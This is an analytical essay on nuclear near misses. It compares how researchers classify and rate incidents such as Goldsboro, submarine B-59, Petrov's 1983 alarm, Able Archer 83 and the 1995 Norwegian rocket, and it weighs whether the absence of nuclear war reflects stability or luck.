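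Misclassifying an event can leave a category empty. Baum and colleagues report no incident that could have led to an accidental detonation on foreign soil. Yet they list the crash of a nuclear-armed American bomber at Thule, in Greenland, under home soil, and they omit the 1966 accident in which a bomber dropped four hydrogen bombs around Palomares, Spain. An analyst who relied on their count of zero would underestimate the risk of a scenario that Baum and colleagues consider especially likely to look like a deliberate attack. They also give the NORAD alarm of November 1979 as an example of human error, following the Pentagon's misleading "wrong tape" story, though it could equally be classed as a technical glitch.

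### Inclination and threshold

To rate how close an event came, researchers need some idea of what it came close to. Baum and colleagues use the threshold at which a state's inclination to use nuclear weapons turns into a launch. They define the threshold in the same units as the inclination, so a leader with a threshold of 8 launches once his inclination reaches 8. They count only the inclinations of people with both the authority and the physical ability to launch.

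Nobody can observe a leader's inclination to use nuclear weapons or the threshold at which he would use them, so the model treats both as uncertain. The probability of nuclear use at a given moment is the probability that inclination is at or above the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader's threshold is equally likely to be 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10, and that a false alarm in a quiet month would raise his inclination to 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7, also with equal probability. Inclination is at or above the threshold in three of the 25 combinations, so the chance of a launch is 12 per cent. If a crisis had already added two points to his inclination, the same false alarm would do so in ten combinations, and the chance would be 40 per cent. An analyst who knows only that the alarm happened, and not what else was going on that month, cannot say how close it came to causing a launch.

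The full model adds up two kinds of risk:

yearly rate of nuclear war = (rate of threats × chance that a threat leads to a deliberate first strike) + (rate of false beliefs of attack × chance that a false belief leads to "retaliation")

The model divides threats into three forms: a direct war involving at least one nuclear-armed state, a proxy war, and a crisis without fighting. Each can escalate deliberately or inadvertently, which gives six scenarios. A state may also "retaliate" against an imaginary attack, in which case it is striking first. Its false belief can follow a real nuclear explosion that was not an act of war (four scenarios) or a false alarm (four more).

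The model defines what a closeness rating would have to estimate, but historians can seldom make that estimate. In some accounts of the Soviet submarine incident, the captain was ready to fire and a fellow officer refused, which would mean that the captain had crossed his threshold but the vessel as a whole had not. According to the communications officer on board, the crew never came close to firing on purpose. These accounts imply very different inclinations to fire, and the model provides no way to choose between them.

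### One false alarm under three schemes

The three schemes give different labels to the satellite warning that Stanislav Petrov rejected in September 1983. Lewis and Pelopidas classify it as a case of near nuclear use and give the cause as "technical error". They chose their cases to study human judgement, and Petrov's judgement was the barrier that held, but the label describes the fault in the satellite system. In a later text on the alarm, Chatham House stresses the intense distrust between the two governments and the fact that both sides had nuclear forces close to hair-trigger alert.

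Tertrais classes the same night as a technical incident, and by his general verdict it was "not-so-close" at most. In Baum's scheme it is a false alarm, with no rating. Which scenario it fits depends on the cause. If the satellite picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds, which is the usual explanation, then a real, non-military event looked like an attack. If the software is blamed for misreading the light, the alarm was a technology glitch.

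An analyst could correctly apply all of these labels, because each describes a different part of the sequence. The inclination model describes yet another part. Petrov could not launch anything, so his own inclination did not matter, and his superiors' inclination presumably rose very little because he told them the warning was false. By this model, the Soviet Union stayed far from its threshold that night. But a less sceptical officer might have passed the warning up as genuine, and how close the event was depends on what his superiors would have done then.

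### What becomes known

Researchers can list a near miss only if someone noticed it, recorded or remembered it, and later disclosed it. This is more likely in some countries than in others. Baum and colleagues expect that they found a larger share of American incidents than of other countries' incidents, because the United States is relatively open and many people have studied it. Of the 15 false alarms on their list, the United States received the warning in nine and the Soviet Union or Russia in four. All three weapon accidents on the list involved American weapons.

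The imbalance also depends on the rule for including cases. Chatham House lists the Soviet Union or Russia as a state involved in six of its 13 cases, and the United States in only four. Lewis and Pelopidas excluded weapon accidents and contingency plans, which removed much of what American archives document best. They have no Chinese or North Korean cases but warn readers not to take this as a sign of safety. They add that states should not be penalised for openness, a fair concern because simply ranking states by number of incidents would reward secrecy.

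Outsiders may know little about nuclear incidents even in a democracy such as France. *France* (Pelopidas, 2019), a survey of the country's nuclear command and control, describes obstacles to checking claims about the system, including claims about accidents and close calls. Baum's list contains one French false alarm, involving a Mirage IV bomber. Readers cannot tell from this whether France had few such incidents or kept others quiet.

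Secrecy also distorts the apparent trend over time. Baum's list has only two false alarms after 1995, both of which became public at once: the Russian radar detection of an Israeli missile test during the Syrian crisis in 2013, and the Hawaii alert of 2018. Warning systems may have improved since the Cold War, and Baum's group thinks they probably have with respect to technical glitches. But researchers understand the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 well largely because of documents released decades later, and comparable documents from the 2000s may still be classified. Lewis and Pelopidas point out that American agencies compete over declassification and sometimes reclassify papers they have already released, so the passage of time may not make these documents public.

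These omissions make the lists too short, so Bennett treats the known cases as a lower bound. That is reasonable for the number of initiating events, but it does not mean that the average event was closer to disaster than the known ones. The missing events could be mostly trivial faults that nobody recorded, or mostly serious ones that embarrassed officials hid. Dramatic events are also more likely to be retold.

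### From a count to a rate

Dividing the number of near misses on each list by the years it covers gives about 0.2 a year for Lewis and Pelopidas, 0.5 for Tertrais and 0.8 for Baum and colleagues, leaving out the Second World War. If an analyst assumes that one near miss in a hundred ends in nuclear war, the yearly risk is roughly 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 per cent. The estimate quadruples from the shortest list to the longest solely because the rule for inclusion changes.

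Her mistake is to keep closeness fixed while changing the list. A looser rule admits more harmless events, so the rate should rise and the average closeness should fall. Anthony Barrett, one of Baum's co-authors, has modelled false alarms as moving up through the American conferences described earlier, with a probability for each step. In the eighteen months to June 1980, the command posts held 147 Missile Display Conferences on possible threats and four Threat Assessment Conferences, so about one in 37 went up a level. If an analyst also counts the routine conferences, the 147 becomes 3,850, and the same four Threat Assessment Conferences mean that only about one in 960 went up.

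The engineer Martin Hellman's model of a crisis like the one over Cuba also shows, with much smaller numbers, that counting events that stopped short of a crisis raises the rate of initiating events but lowers the probability that one becomes a crisis. As Baum and colleagues describe it, he counted three initiating events in fifty years: the Cuban missile crisis, President Reagan's threat of a new naval blockade of Cuba and NATO's plans for missile defence in eastern Europe. This gave him a rate of 0.06 a year. One of the three became a full crisis, so he put the probability of that step at a third. Had he counted the missile crisis alone, the rate would have been 0.02 and the probability 1, and multiplying them would still have given one such crisis in fifty years.

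Hellman had no historical frequency for the steps that follow the crisis, so he assumed a probability between 0.1 and 0.5 that such a crisis leads to nuclear use, and the same range for nuclear use becoming full-scale war. These two ranges make his estimate vary by a factor of 25, from about 0.02 to 0.5 per cent a year. Baum's group objects that he should also have used ranges for the earlier steps, because with slightly different luck there could have been one initiating event or five.

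Averaging also assumes that the events have enough in common. According to *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), scholars tend to treat nuclear crises as if they share one underlying logic, but disagree about what it is. If the confrontation over Berlin and the war in Kargil worked differently, their average closeness to nuclear war would be a poor guide to either, and an even poorer guide to an incident caused by a faulty computer chip.

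An analyst could avoid averages by estimating closeness separately for each event and adding up the results. The sum is the number of nuclear wars one would have expected from the whole list. Suppose a list has fifty events with a closeness of one in 10,000 and one event with a closeness of one in ten. The fifty together contribute 0.005 expected wars and the single event contributes 0.1, so removing all fifty would lower the total by only about 5 per cent. Most arguments over what belongs on a list concern events like the fifty, but the total depends far more on how close a few disputed cases came, such as the submarine off Cuba and the satellite alarm of 1983.

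## How close the disputed cases came to nuclear use

The few disputed cases carry most of the risk, and an analyst has to examine them one at a time. She can count the barriers that remained when the event ended, ask whether they could have failed together, and look for the smallest change in the facts that would have led to nuclear use. She also has to decide which facts to hold fixed. If she fixes all of them, every survived event has a closeness of zero, because it did not end in nuclear use. She can instead fix only the initiating event and let other facts vary, such as who was on duty or how a switch was set, so that her estimate is informative about the next event of the same kind.

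### Four safety mechanisms at Goldsboro

A count of a weapon's safety barriers can be a badly misleading measure of risk, as an accident in January 1961 shows. A B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs of about 4 megatons each fell out. Both were sealed-pit weapons, which carry their nuclear material permanently inside the explosives. Three years earlier, according to papers in *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (National Security Archive, 2014), the Joint Chiefs of Staff had called the risk of an accidental detonation of such weapons a "negligible factor", partly because four separate control mechanisms had to operate first.

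In a secret memo of 22 October 1969, Parker F. Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia National Laboratories, found that three of the four safety mechanisms in one bomb had failed in the 1961 accident. Jones wrote it in response to a passage in a book by the physicist Ralph Lapp. The journalist Eric Schlosser later obtained the memo, and the *Guardian* published it with a report in 2013. *Maybe there is a God after all* (2013), on Dilip Simeon's blog, reproduces that report. *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013), in the Los Angeles Times, adds from the memo that one of the four mechanisms had no effect in the air and that the break-up of the aircraft defeated two others, which left only one barrier.

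Suppose each mechanism fails in one accident out of a hundred, a figure invented for illustration. If the four fail independently, one accident in 100 million ends in a detonation. If the accident itself disables three of them, one in a hundred does. Counting four independent mechanisms was correct for a bomb in a storage bunker, but in this example it understates the risk by a factor of a million for a bomb in a disintegrating aircraft.

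The historian Alex Wellerstein explains the sequence in *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013), with extracts from a 1987 Sandia review. Each bomb had an arming pin that came out only if pulled sideways, so a fall should not have moved it. But a lanyard connected the pin to the cockpit, and when the weapons bay twisted, the lanyard pulled the pin from one bomb. That bomb's generator then supplied power, its pressure switches and timer worked in order, its parachute opened, and when it hit the ground a crush switch sent the signal to fire. The arm/safe switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was set to "safe" and blocked the signal. Some people doubt the story because an implosion bomb explodes properly only if all its explosive charges fire at the same instant, which is unlikely in an accident. Wellerstein answers that the bomb would have fired them all in the normal way.

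Sandia's investigators reported in 1961 that the switch had worked as intended, but its general reliability was more doubtful. Jones thought an electrical jolt could easily have shorted it. In an internal Sandia film that Wellerstein describes, engineers mention some thirty other incidents in which the same type of switch had operated inadvertently. These incidents show that the switch could fail, but not how often, because the engineers do not say on how many flights it stayed in position.

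The other bomb's parachute did not open, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. Its switch was also at "safe" when it fell, but the hard landing turned the switch's indicator to "armed" and damaged the contacts the bomb needed to explode. The bomb that landed softly still worked, but its switch did not move. Links between parts can therefore reduce the danger as well as increase it, and an analyst has to study the mechanism to find out which they do.

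The Goldsboro accident came close to a nuclear explosion. The smallest change that would have caused one was a different switch position on the bomb with the open parachute. The accident probably came much less close to starting a nuclear war. A 1959 Sandia study warned that someone might mistake such an accident for the start of an attack, but Wellerstein points out that a single bomb in North Carolina, with no enemy bomber approaching, would have been an odd first strike.

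Engineers could examine the wreckage at Goldsboro, but a 2001 history of Sandia's safety work, which the National Security Archive published in 2022, still contains the admission that such risks "cannot ever be really known". In most of the famous cases, people were the barriers to nuclear use, and the evidence is mainly their later accounts.

### The submarine B-59

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines left their northern base for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. American forces did not know about the torpedoes. On 27 October, the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, American ships and aircraft were hunting one of the submarines, B-59, and dropping practice depth charges to signal it to surface. B-59 surfaced that night because its batteries had run down. The next day it dived and escaped.

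*This One Soviet Submarine Nearly Started World War III* (The National Interest, 2020) gives the popular version. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the use of the nuclear torpedo, and his political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, agreed. Their approval would normally have been enough. But Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, happened to be on board and also had a say. According to some accounts, he argued with Savitsky at length until the captain calmed down. If this is right, a very small change would have led to nuclear use, since Arkhipov could have sailed on one of the other three submarines.

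The story comes from Vadim Orlov, who headed the radio intercept unit on B-59. The Russian journalist Alexander Mozgovoi first published it in a newspaper in 1995 and later in a book, *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002). In Orlov's telling, Savitsky, the captain, shouted that they would sink the Americans and die themselves, but then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov describes no vote or veto, so the best-known detail of the story, Arkhipov's lone refusal, needs another source.

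A 2022 posting by the National Security Archive, which draws on interviews by its historian Svetlana Savranskaya, places the danger after the submarine had surfaced. Savitsky climbed to the conning tower with Arkhipov and met searchlights, gunfire and aircraft flying 20 to 30 metres overhead. He thought the Americans were attacking and war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and for the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but he could not get down quickly because a signalling officer with his equipment was blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called him back, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

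The evidence for this version is also weak. It relies heavily on a 2012 interview with Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines and saw none of this. Orlov and two other officers from B-59 confirm the order, but they were not on the tower either. Savitsky had died before the story came out. Arkhipov spoke about it in public only once, at a Moscow conference in 1997. He said that the captain could have dived by instinct, and that once the boat was under water nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been firing at it or past it. "That is war," he added. He did not describe his own part, and he used the word "nuclear" only when mentioning Mozgovoi's headline.

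Arkhipov's reluctance makes the core of the account more credible. He resented Mozgovoi's story as an attempt to defame the Soviet Navy, yet still described a situation in which a captain might believe he was at war. The submarine commanders' draft report of December 1962 mentions no incident on B-59. This is poor evidence that nothing happened, because the commanders were about to brief their superiors and had strong reason not to mention one.

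Before the torpedo could be fired, someone still had to carry Savitsky's order below, the torpedo officer had to obey it, and the crew had to prepare the weapon. These barriers were not independent, because everyone below would have heard from the captain that war had started and would have had no quick way to check. *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* (Savranskaya, 2005) concludes that unreliable communications and faulty equipment might have prompted the commanders to consider using nuclear weapons more than once, and another National Security Archive (2012) posting describes extreme heat on board. Exhausted men working in those conditions would probably have made the same mistake as their captain.

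On balance, the evidence suggests that the captain of B-59 believed for a minute or two that he was under attack and called for his nuclear torpedo. It does not support the story that three officers held a formal vote, and nobody knows whether the torpedo crew would have obeyed. B-59 is the disputed case most likely to have come close to nuclear use. The captain had the weapon on board, no one outside could have corrected him after a dive, and the torpedo might have been fired if a stairway had not been blocked.

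### What Petrov's report could have set off

Unlike Savitsky, Petrov had no weapon at hand. On 26 September 1983 he rejected a satellite warning of one American missile launch and then four more. According to *Nuclear false alarm* in Physics Today, he disbelieved the warning mainly because he expected a real attack to involve a barrage of missiles rather than five, he considered the satellite system unproven, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual.

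Petrov called the command centre above his own and insisted that the alarm was false. This took courage, because the system's designers had been proud that computers, not people, would make this assessment. *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* (The Conversation) instead describes him breaking protocol and averting a "panicked retaliation" by saying nothing to his superiors, but silence could not have kept the alarm secret, because the computer sent it up the chain automatically.

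Above him were at least three more command centres, those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Only the General Staff, together with the political leadership, could have acted on the warning, and even they probably would not have launched anything. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian strategic forces, said in an interview for Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) that the standard procedure is to wait for actual nuclear explosions on Russian territory. Soviet planners had built their forces to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. During the 1980s they were working towards an option to launch missiles while an attack was still arriving, but this too required actual explosions first.

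If Petrov had confirmed the alarm and everyone above him had believed it, the result would probably have been a preliminary command, an order that makes the forces able to retaliate. That would have been serious because Soviet forces would have been readier to fire at a time of deep mistrust, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. American intelligence might have noticed and responded. But the procedure required a nuclear explosion before it could go further, and the sunlit cloud behind the alarm could not have produced one.

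The barriers above Petrov were partly independent. Radar does not detect reflected sunlight, which probably caused the alarm, so it could not have made the same error. An analysis on armscontrol.ru suggests that the sun, the American missile fields and the satellite had lined up near the autumn equinox. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began dedicating a satellite in a different orbit to backing up the others, which fits this explanation. The human assessors were less independent of one another, because they shared the same political fear and a confident report from below would have influenced those above.

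The alarm would have led to a launch only if Petrov had judged it differently, three command centres had agreed despite radars detecting nothing, and the leadership had abandoned its policy of waiting. The last barrier is the hardest to assess because outsiders know the policy mostly from later reconstructions, and nobody knows whether frightened leaders would have followed it. Still, the available evidence indicates that the alarm fell well short of nuclear use, and it does not support the belief that Petrov alone prevented a war. Petrov could not have known how far the alarm was from causing a launch, and he made the right decision with the information he had.

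### Able Archer 83

Six weeks later, from 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staffs rehearsed the move to nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer 83. In the script, Soviet forces invaded West Germany with chemical weapons, and NATO answered with chemical weapons of its own, then limited nuclear strikes and finally an all-out attack. NATO held similar exercises every year. Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders believed this one was cover for a real attack, and whether they considered striking first.

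The claim that Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise, made Soviet leaders fear a nuclear attack depends largely on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. He remembered telegrams from Moscow on 8 or 9 November suggesting that the Americans might have begun the countdown to war. He linked these fears to RYaN, a Warsaw Pact intelligence project for detecting preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles 2020) traces most of the evidence to four publications, all versions of Gordievsky's recollections. The documents Gordievsky smuggled out confirm that RYaN existed, but none of them connects it with the exercise.

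American intelligence was sceptical at first. A May 1984 special estimate by the intelligence officer Fritz Ermarth concluded that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. Ermarth later described Soviet behaviour at the time as "just rattling their pots and pans".

Leonard Perroots, the general in charge of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe during the exercise, disagreed. He had seen Warsaw Pact forces go on higher alert and advised against raising American readiness to match. Over the following years he became convinced that war had been close, and he said so in January 1989 as he was leaving his post as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency.

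His protest led the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent body that advises the White House, to re-examine the records and interview British and American officials. Its report of February 1990, which the government declassified in 2015, criticised the earlier assessments. The board found that key Soviet leaders genuinely believed the United States was seeking a military superiority that might lead to a sudden attack. It was more cautious about the exercise itself, writing that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" that it was a cover for an attack, but that the depth of their concern was hard to judge. The report is the strongest official document supporting the alarming view, but the board did not claim in it that a Soviet strike was near.

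Simon Miles, a historian who used East German, Czechoslovak and some Soviet papers, rejects even the cautious version. In his account, RYaN was a research project on using computers to analyse intelligence and was years away from producing a usable warning. Its planners wanted to track signs such as full car parks at government buildings, blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock, and they did not settle their list of 292 indicators until 1986. A month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told East German colleagues that the central decisions about the project had not yet been made. Miles adds that Warsaw Pact observers had watched earlier versions of the exercise calmly and understood their purpose. In their memoirs, Soviet officials barely mention Able Archer and treat the shooting down of the Korean airliner as the dangerous moment of that year. Miles later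 called the war scare a myth in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021).

Nate Jones, who published the board's report with other declassified papers, argues that the Soviet Union was preparing for a real surprise attack. Miles objects that all but one of Jones's documents are Western, so they can show only what American officials thought the Soviets believed. *Standing on the Brink*, in The Nation, makes a similar point about a 2007 documentary on the scare, which had to fill gaps in the documents with major assumptions. The CIA historian Benjamin Fischer thinks American analysts underestimated how much their own forces' manoeuvres had frightened Moscow, but he does not think the exercise nearly caused a war.

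Miles's evidence about RYaN counts strongly against Gordievsky's explanation, because an unfinished computer project could hardly have persuaded the leadership to strike. It counts less against Perroots's account, which concerned military forces rather than a KGB project. Soviet commanders could have raised their readiness without consulting the KGB's computers or informing East Berlin. Miles calls the East European archives an imperfect substitute for Russian ones that remain closed.

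The situation would most plausibly have become worse if Perroots had recommended a matching alert. Soviet officers would have seen American forces prepare for war during an exercise about starting one, and they might have taken this as confirmation of their fears. Even so, a first strike would have needed a decision by Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader. In 1981 he had told the head of the East German secret police that the United States was preparing for war but not willing to start one. The evidence supports real anxiety in Moscow and higher readiness in some Warsaw Pact forces, but no one has yet produced evidence that Soviet leaders considered striking first.

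### The Norwegian research rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage rocket from Norway's coast to study the northern lights. It climbed to 1,453 kilometres, according to a history page of the US European Command. Officers at the Olenegorsk radar station in north-west Russia could not identify it at once. *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2022) explains that the rocket's altitude and distance resembled those of a submarine-launched American Trident missile. Norway had told more than thirty countries, including Russia, about the launch, but the notice had not reached the radar crew.

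Russian officers had a reason to take even a single missile seriously. They thought an attacker might first explode one warhead at high altitude to blind their radars and then launch the main strike. The next day President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had, for the first time, used his "black suitcase", the command case that connects the president with his military leaders. He said he and his commanders had followed the rocket's path from beginning to end.

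Accounts collected by Russia Matters differ widely on how dangerous the incident was. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age", because a leader had never before opened such a case over what looked like a real threat. Joseph Cirincione, an American arms-control specialist, wrote in 2013 that Yeltsin had only a few minutes to decide, and that he believed senior officers had advised a launch. Vladimir Dvorkin, who directed a research institute of the Russian Defence Ministry, saw no danger at all. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, accepts that the system activated the case, but says that officers resolved the matter within minutes and that the alert reportedly never reached the crews at missile bases.

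Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin. He thinks it probably stopped at the command center of the early-warning army, and he finds it plausible that officials staged the scene with the nuclear briefcase for Yeltsin the next day. He rated the danger at about three out of ten.

There were motives for such a performance. Two days after the launch, the newspaper *Kommersant* suggested that Yeltsin wanted to remind the West of Russia's nuclear power while the war in Chechnya was damaging the army's reputation. *Izvestia* reported in 1997 that the missile-defence forces had also used the incident, to show Yeltsin their importance and delay a plan to put them under the Strategic Missile Forces. Yeltsin's statement, which many accounts rely on, therefore came from a politician with a reason to make it, though none of this proves that anyone staged the scene.

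Whether Yeltsin opened the nuclear briefcase matters less than the prominence of the dispute suggests. If it stayed closed, the alarm ended several levels below the president. If he did open it, he saw one rocket flying away from Russia in a fairly calm period. According to the Nuclear Museum, the exact sequence of events is unknown, but he could most likely see that no full-scale attack was under way, since Russian satellites still watched for American land-based missiles around the clock. A misleading radar track could not affect those satellites. For this rocket to have led to a Russian launch, its direction, the satellite picture, the political climate and probably Russian policy on retaliation would all have had to be different. Of the disputed cases, this one was probably the furthest from nuclear use.

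The political climate may have mattered most. Chatham House compares the rocket with Petrov's alarm and Able Archer partly to study how the security environment affects nuclear decisions. However small the danger was that day, the undelivered notice is still a reason to worry about how often such events happen, because a routine paperwork failure was enough to start a false alarm.

### Witnesses, archives and the person on duty

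Late testimony is a problem in most of these cases. Orlov's story about B-59 appeared 33 years after the event, and Ketov gave his interview after almost fifty. Gordievsky's recollections first reached the public in 1988, and Perroots waited until the end of his career. Yeltsin is the exception; he spoke the next day. Even an honest witness may not know how close an event came to nuclear use. Petrov knew what his screen showed and what he told his superiors, but not what the General Staff would have done with a different report.

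The documents that could settle such questions are mostly Soviet or Russian, and many remain closed, including papers on Operation Kama (the deployment that took B-59 to Cuba) and most of the KGB's archives. Opening them could make some cases look less dangerous and others more so. Historians who used East European archives have reached less alarming conclusions about Able Archer than those who relied on Western ones. The surviving Soviet report on B-59 concealed an incident that several officers later described, so other naval records might make that case look worse.

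In three of the cases, the judgement of one officer stands out, namely Arkhipov, Petrov or Perroots. Lewis and Pelopidas count such interventions as luck, while Tertrais can treat them as part of how the system normally works. They disagree partly about whether another officer in the same post would have done the same. Petrov's job was to assess warnings, the radars would soon have contradicted the satellites, and a colleague on the same shift might well have reached his conclusion a few minutes later. Perroots was also doing his job, though a more anxious general could easily have recommended a matching alert. Arkhipov's case fits the system view least well. If he was on B-59 by coincidence, as the popular account has it, then it was luck that he was there, although he deserves the credit for staying calm.

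## The argument from survival to stability, and the reply from luck

Whether Arkhipov counts as luck or as part of the system matters for more than his own case. Many strategists look at the survival record, meaning the years and near misses since 1945 that passed without nuclear use in war, and infer that the nuclear order is stable. The inference needs four premises:

1. The system has gone through severe tests.
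2. An unstable system would probably have failed them.
3. A lasting feature of the system prevented failure: fear of retaliation, prudent leaders or good safeguards.
4. That feature will persist.

A critic has to refute only one of these claims. Those who say the world has been lucky mainly attack the claim about a lasting feature, but each of the others also has problems.

### How severe the tests were

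The historian John Lewis Gaddis made the broad case that the peace had been severely tested in his 1986 essay on what he called the long peace. For four decades the United States and the Soviet Union had quarrelled over matters that would have justified a major war in any earlier age, without fighting one.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the single severe test people cite most often. Allison (2022), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, recalls that Kennedy privately told his brother the risk of nuclear war was between one in three and even. Allison thinks nothing historians have discovered since then lowers that estimate. A review essay from the US Marine Corps University, also called *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, finds that recent histories tend to treat the crisis as "a lucky draw and a near-catastrophe" rather than an American victory.

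Kennedy's estimate is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, gives it as the chance of war with the Soviet Union, not of nuclear war specifically. Stigler asks how serious the threat was and allows that Kennedy may have been too pessimistic. A leader's guess during a crisis shows how frightened he was and is only indirect evidence of how much danger there was.

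The premise that past crises were dangerous tests of the system also conflicts with a claim that often accompanies it. Tertrais holds that no incident since the Second World War came close to nuclear use. If he is right, it seems that the tests were mild, and passing them proves little about the system's strength.

A defender of the argument can reply by measuring a test's severity by the size of the disturbance instead of its closeness to disaster. A crash test is severe if the car hits the wall at high speed, even if the dummy comes out intact. Similarly, a false alarm can be a severe test because it looks like an all-out attack, yet remain far from nuclear use because the barriers deal with it within minutes. The NORAD alarm of November 1979 was such a test for the officers who compared the display with the sensors, and they passed. It did not test President Carter's judgement, because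 the warning never reached him. Anyone who uses this defence therefore has to say which barrier each event tested, and the known false alarms tested warning officers far more often than leaders.

The more events that supporters of the luck explanation describe as nearly fatal, the harder it is to believe that luck alone got the world through all of them. Five independent events, each with an even chance of disaster, would all end well only once in 32 times. Survival by luck is easier to believe if only one or two of the many cases were very close and the rest were distant.

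### Whether an unstable system would have failed

An essay from the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, lists disasters that nuclear experts have feared, including surprise attacks, accidental wars, lost arms races and nuclear terrorism. None has happened. According to the essay, either we are "the luckiest people in history" or the early nuclear thinkers overestimated how delicate the balance of terror was.

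The historian Francis Gavin (2020) gives the fullest version of this complaint in *How Dangerous?*, a chapter written shortly before the seventieth anniversary of Hiroshima. He recalls that by 1947 people considered a third world war with nuclear weapons all but inevitable. Later experts expected the bomb to spread to dozens of less responsible states, and some thought it nearly certain that terrorists would set one off on American soil. Gavin calls this forecasting record abysmal and thinks that alarm has led Washington into costly and aggressive policies against countries that might build a bomb.

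But failed forecasts count against the forecasters without showing that the system was stable. A dangerous system can get through eighty years with ordinary luck. The number of dangerous systems that the record since 1945 rules out depends on how many independent tests there were.

Gavin himself raises a different doubt, that there may have been little war to prevent. The Soviet Union came out of the Second World War devastated and the United States did not want territory, so the two might never have fought even without nuclear weapons. He argues that conquest has since become largely unprofitable, because trade and farm productivity have made land less valuable and nationalism has made occupation expensive. If so, the absence of war is weak evidence that deterrence worked.

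This explanation covers deliberate wars of conquest much better than accidents and false alarms, which happen whether or not anyone wants territory. It also fits poorly with the crises over Berlin and Cuba, which Gavin thinks would have been unlikely without nuclear weapons. If he is right, the weapons created some of the crises whose peaceful outcome their defenders now cite as proof of stability.

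Gavin criticises alarmists, but he does not conclude that the nuclear order is stable. He writes that nobody really knows why there has never been a thermonuclear war, and that declassified documents show many Cold War crises were more dangerous than scholars had thought. *New Article by Senior Advisor Francis J. Gavin*, a Wilson Center notice, describes a review essay in which he asked both sides of the best-known debate over the spread of nuclear weapons to revise their arguments in light of the archives. In that debate, Kenneth Waltz expected nuclear states to be cautious, while Scott Sagan expected their military organisations to make mistakes.

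### Fear, prudence and safeguards

Waltz, an American political scientist, gave the classic argument from fear in a 1981 paper, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better*. A leader who starts a conventional war can hope to win with tolerable losses. In a confrontation between nuclear powers, even a small chance of escalation puts the country's survival at risk, and a leader need not be especially wise or kind to see this. As Gavin summarises Waltz and like-minded thinkers, few political goals are worth a nuclear war, so states may push their claims up to a point but will back off far short of one. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* attributes to this school the further claim that nuclear weapons suppress the temptation to escalate at every level of a crisis. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis, who wrote that the weapons brought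 "great security and enormous insecurity" together, because people expect a nuclear war to be so terrible that it is very unlikely. The think tank adds that nuclear use has become taboo, a different kind of restraint because it does not depend on retaliation.

Fear of retaliation has not stopped every attack. *A Bet Portrayed as a Certainty*, a 2015 chapter by Pelopidas, rejects the claim that nuclear weapons have deterred other powers from invading the states that own them. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, when Israel probably already had the bomb, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. Waltz's supporters can answer that the attackers in both wars wanted limited territory and did not plan to destroy the state they attacked. That answer is reasonable, but it narrows the claim to threats against a state's existence.

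Deterrence of lesser challenges is harder to explain. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* (International Organization, 2025) begins by observing that no state would deliberately launch a strategic nuclear strike unless its existence was at stake, so a threat to do so over something smaller, such as a city, is not credible. The economist Thomas Schelling had proposed a solution in 1960. A government can let a confrontation get somewhat out of hand, which creates a shared risk that war will start without anyone choosing it. Schelling called this the threat that leaves something to chance, and strategists call the tactic brinkmanship. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) counts accidents and leaders' self-control among the sources of the risk.

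Brinkmanship makes it hard to treat deterrence and luck as rival explanations. A brinkmanship threat frightens the other side only if there is a real chance that events will escape control. When a leader backs down for that reason, deterrence has worked, but it was partly luck that nothing went wrong first. A state that won ten such confrontations would have a record of successful deterrence, but it would also have taken the same kind of gamble ten times.

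Tertrais favours prudence as the explanation, since he finds that the people in charge of nuclear weapons have been careful, with rare exceptions. Gavin's archival work supplies good examples. American officials seriously considered preventive action against the Soviet Union in the 1940s, China in the 1960s and North Korea in the 1990s, but held back each time. After China's first nuclear test in October 1964, President Johnson asked a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defence, how to respond. The committee studied options ranging from attacking nuclear states, even allied ones, to helping friendly countries get the bomb. It advised Johnson to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons by every means short of preventive action, and the United States came to accept a nuclear China.

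Though rare, the exceptions matter because in some states one person can order a launch. Stigler finds it sobering that Kennedy chose to begin a confrontation that he thought had such a high chance of ending in war. Someone who thinks leaders are prudent would say that Kennedy expected worse trouble if he left the missiles in Cuba, and that both leaders then worked hard to find a way out. Both judgements may be correct, in which case leaders can be prudent once a crisis has begun and still take very large risks in starting it.

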